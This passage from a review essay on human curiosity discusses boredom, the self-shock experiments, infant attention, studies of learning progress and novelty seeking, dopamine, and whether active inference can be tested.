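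Like Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, the cubicle met the students' bodily needs. If people simply disliked prediction error, the students should have become more content as they got used to it. But they had other reasons to leave, such as missing their friends. Some also began to see things that weren't there, so their experience may have become less predictable.

Low stimulation can also be pleasant. In flotation studies, people lie in warm, very salty water in a dark, quiet pool or tank, usually for about an hour. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein et al., 2018), 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders reported feeling much less anxious after a single session. The study did not compare them with similar people who rested in some other way, so the water and darkness may not explain all of the improvement. The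 result is still hard to reconcile with any theory that people always want more stimulation. However, an hour's rest is very different from days in a cubicle, and someone who seeks novelty might enjoy floating because it is new to them.

In most of the studies in *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014), students sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes without their phones and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Their average enjoyment was 5.12 on a nine-point scale, close to the midpoint. In another study, the researchers randomly assigned 30 people at home either to think or to do something such as read or listen to music. The thinkers rated their enjoyment at 3.20 and the others at 6.87.

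This preference also appears outside the United States. *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2019) reports a replication with 2,557 people in 11 countries, and in every country those who did something enjoyed themselves more than those who thought. However, someone reading a good novel encounters new things, learns and is sometimes surprised, so the preference doesn't show which of these they wanted.

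### Why people gave themselves electric shocks

In *Just think*, participants first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and could press a button to receive the same shock. Of the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid it, 18 pressed the button at least once (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women). One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to shock themselves.

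Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, dispute this reading. They point out that 57% of those 42 people never pressed the button, and that participants on average rated the shock as only slightly unpleasant. When the researchers asked the 18 who had pressed it why, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. People who shocked themselves also didn't report enjoying their thoughts less than the others did.

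In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) say that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking. They were surprised that participants did not enjoy it much, even with time to choose their topics in advance. This is a fair defence of the claim that people find it hard to entertain themselves with their thoughts, but it doesn't show that participants pressed the button to escape.

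Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested the escape explanation in four experiments. They reasoned that someone who only wanted a distraction would choose the least painful one. In the first experiment, 70 people could press buttons for a mild shock, a familiar medium one, a strong one or one of random strength. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves, and most tried every kind. In the third experiment, one button did nothing, and 88% of the 34 participants still gave themselves shocks. They preferred mild shocks, though, pressing that button a median of 13.5 times, compared with 6.5 for the button that did nothing and 5.5 for the strong shock.

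The fourth experiment gave 91 people a single button and prompted some to think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones. About 59% shocked themselves, with no reliable difference between the groups. In both experiments that recorded the timing, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes. This fits curiosity better than a need to escape, which should have grown over time.

The second experiment, which tested curiosity most directly, gave mixed results. Participants tried every button beforehand, so they had less to find out, and 80% then shocked themselves, compared with 89% in the first experiment. Eder and colleagues call this a significant fall, but their test seems to treat the 89% as an exact figure. Allowing for chance variation in both percentages, a fall this large would occur roughly one time in ten even if trying the buttons made no difference. The median number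 of shocks rose from 10 to 22, although people who were only curious should have needed fewer.

Curiosity probably explains why many people pressed the button once or twice, but not why some kept pressing it. Once a person knows what the shock feels like, another one teaches them very little and causes little prediction error. Some people may prefer a strong sensation to none. The experiments count against the view that people seek low error, since sitting still was more predictable, but they also suggest that seeking information doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

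### Choosing how hard a task to take on

Infants offer a simpler test because nobody has told them to learn or to entertain themselves. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 7- and 8-month-olds sequences of events and recorded when they looked away. They measured each event's complexity by its surprise under an ideal-learner model. Infants were most likely to look away when the surprise was very low or very high.

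Kidd and colleagues found that infants looked longest at moderately predictable events. This is evidence against both the view that infants seek low prediction error and the view that they seek high error. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants try to take in information at an intermediate rate. That may be right, but infants might also look away from very surprising events because they can't follow them.

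If people prefer whatever they can currently learn from, their preferences should change as they learn. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports such a change. A fixed preference for moderate complexity would predict this only if complexity depended on what the person already knew.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested learning progress directly. In their online game, 382 adults guessed which of two foods monsters from four families liked. In three families, a monster's appearance predicted its favourite food, by a rule that was easy in one family and harder in the next two. In the fourth, the food was random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about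 all four families for a test, and let the others choose as they liked.

People without a learning goal spent 33% of their time on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, while those preparing for a test spent 21% and 37%. On average, people leaned towards low error without a learning goal and towards high error with one. The second group had reason to think there was a rule to find, so they probably did not want randomness for its own sake.

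The researchers then modelled how attractive each family was to each person:

attractiveness = a × success rate + b × learning progress

The success rate was the proportion of correct guesses in the person's last 15 attempts at that family. Learning progress was the difference between the success rates in the earlier and later parts of those attempts. A negative *a* means that the person prefers harder families, and a positive *b* means that they prefer families in which their success rate is changing. For more than 70% of people in each group, this model described their choices better than a model with only success rate or only learning progress, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

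This result is good evidence that many people are sensitive to progress, but not that most people pursue it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was 0.08 for people without a goal and 0.06 for people with one. The standard deviations were over 0.6, so some people were strongly drawn to progress while others avoided it. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* makes the general point that group results can hide how individuals explore.

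Ten and colleagues also compared people who mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought low success rates. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second group, which spent more time on the random family. Following progress may well have kept people from wasting time. But nobody assigned people to these strategies, so better learners may have experienced more progress and followed it for that reason.

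The measure compares only a few guesses and counts changes in either direction, so noise can register as progress, as it could for Oudeyer and Kaplan's robots. Someone guessing at random would show an average progress of about 0.14, so a person who followed the measure exactly would still have some reason to return to the random monsters.

Two further studies support the role of progress and add a role for novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people tended to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly. When they moved, they favoured environments that looked new or in which they expected to make progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found much the same when 102 four-year-olds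 played a touchscreen game about where characters were hiding. Children who cared more about progress learned better.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as progress. Suppose someone's success rate on an activity falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because they have forgotten how to do it. This fall makes the activity less attractive if only improvements count, but gives the person a reason to return to it if changes in either direction count, as in the monster study. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, favour counting both and say that researchers need new experiments to distinguish the possible definitions. The choice of definition matters for the claim that people value falling error, because someone equally interested in rising error does not simply want error to fall.

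### Whether people get stuck on noise

The monster study's random activity might have attracted people because it looked learnable. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment more like the noisy TV that traps artificial agents. Participants moved between pictures on a screen by clicking one of three disks. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a part of the environment with 50 other pictures. There, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 pictures at random.

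Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers made two of them practically impossible to reach. The goal that everyone found was worth 2 francs for some participants, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. Participants who found the 2-franc goal therefore had a financial reason to keep looking for a better one, but those who found the 4-franc goal did not.

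The researchers analysed data from 57 people. After finding the goal for the first time, those who had found 2 francs took longest to return to it and spent the most time in the random part. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found 4 francs also continued to explore the random part. More than half of the participants could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so they were not exploring simply because they were lost.

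The random part affects each possible motive differently. A jump to one of 50 equally likely pictures has a surprise of about 3.9, even to someone who fully understands how the jumps work. The information gained about how the environment works falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. Novelty also falls, but slowly. After 50 random jumps a person will still not have seen about 18 of the 50 pictures, and after 100 jumps about seven.

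Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning algorithms to people's choices. One rewarded novelty, one information gain and one surprise, while the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The researchers estimated the parameters from two-thirds of the participants and tested the algorithms on the remaining third. The novelty-seeking algorithm described most people best, followed by the one that sought information gain. In the final round, the novelty-seeking algorithm predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

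This is the most direct evidence that people can be drawn to noise, and it counts against the view that they seek only progress or information. It also counts against the view that they seek surprise as such, because novelty described their choices better than surprise did. Random network distillation produces a similar preference in agents by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar observations rather than for failing to predict the next observation.

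However, the experiment gave people several reasons to explore the random part. The first time they reached the fourth picture, any disk they clicked took them there, so everyone saw it. Exploring took only time, and those who had found 2 francs might reasonably have hoped to find a better goal there. The researchers also point out that clicking for a new picture is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media than watching static. They describe their models, which have about 30 parameters, as summaries of the data, and don't claim to have found the process in people's minds. They also excluded four people who took more than three times as many actions as their group's average. Three of the four had found 4 francs. The people excluded may have been inattentive or the keenest explorers.

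The result doesn't clearly refute expected free energy. The algorithm that rewarded information gain rewarded information about how the environment works. Expected free energy can also reward information about which state the agent is in, which a person gets from each random picture. Kandemir and Çelikok showed that this can keep an agent interested in randomness forever. The 2013 score from Schwartenbeck and colleagues would do the same if a person liked all 50 pictures equally, because it rewards plans with many possible outcomes. Fitting either formula to these choices would show whether it fits them better than novelty does.

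People's goals may also determine what they seek. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which novelty explained exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did. But the paper suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty, which would direct them to the actions they understood least.

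### Novelty, surprise and reward in the brain

Xu and colleagues also found that novelty guided people's exploration before they first found a reward, while surprise made them learn faster, which is useful when the environment has changed. Using the same model, they separated signals related to novelty, surprise and reward in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. This suggests that people, like artificial agents, can learn from prediction error without being motivated by it.

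The brain seems to process novelty partly with the same systems it uses for reward. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people chose between pictures, some of them already familiar, to win rewards. The model that best described their choices gave new pictures a bonus in the form of a higher starting value. This bonus was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that also responds to reward, and the associated activity was stronger in people who scored higher on a measure of novelty seeking.

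The overlap supports the idea that novelty can work like a reward, but many processes can activate the same region. The study measured brain activity with a scanner, which can't directly show whether cells released dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards.

Recordings from individual cells in monkeys provide stronger evidence about dopamine. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let monkeys choose whether to find out early how much water they were about to receive. The monkeys preferred to know, even though knowing didn't change the amount, and dopamine cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. This counts against the view that animals want information only when they can use it. It fits both the view that they dislike uncertainty and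 the view that they enjoy finding things out.

### Why prior preferences can fit almost any result

Supporters of active inference could explain each of these results by positing a suitable prior preference, such as variety for the McGill students, rest for people in flotation tanks, and strong sensations for people who shocked themselves. This raises the triviality charge again, and the monster study shows how serious that charge can be.

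Suppose each of an agent's plans leads to one certain outcome and offers no information. A plan's expected free energy is then just the surprise of its outcome under the agent's preferences, −ln p*(o), and the usual rule for choosing between plans gives

probability of choosing the plan = e^(ln p*(o)) = p*(o)

provided the preferred probabilities add up to one. If we treat playing with each family of monsters as an outcome, a theorist can reproduce the first group's average choices exactly by setting the preferred probabilities to 0.33, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, with a little rounding. For the second group, 0.21, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.37 work just as well. The formula would have fitted any other percentages too, so its success tells us nothing about why people chose as they did.

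Adding information gain limits the behaviour the formula can explain only if theorists can't adjust the agent's preferences to compensate. Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that these preferences are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the agent senses. A preference for rarely seen pictures would violate this assumption, because which pictures are rare changes with every click. But researchers still have to measure preferences before the experiment, because otherwise a theorist could choose a set of fixed preferences afterwards to fit the results.

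Some versions of the theory have made risky predictions. A version in which people's only preferences concern food, warmth and other bodily needs predicts that the McGill students would have been happy to stay. To test a richer set of preferences, researchers could first ask people who know exactly what each disk does to choose between pictures, and use those choices to estimate how much they like each picture. The researchers could then place the same people in an environment with a random part and predict how long they will stay there.

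The monster study suggests how such a test could fail. A theorist who estimated preferences from the people without a learning goal would predict that people with one would also spend 33% of their time on the easiest family, but they spent only 21%. The theorist could plausibly reply that the instruction to prepare for a test changed people's preferences, but then the theory also has to predict how much an instruction will change them, and in which direction.
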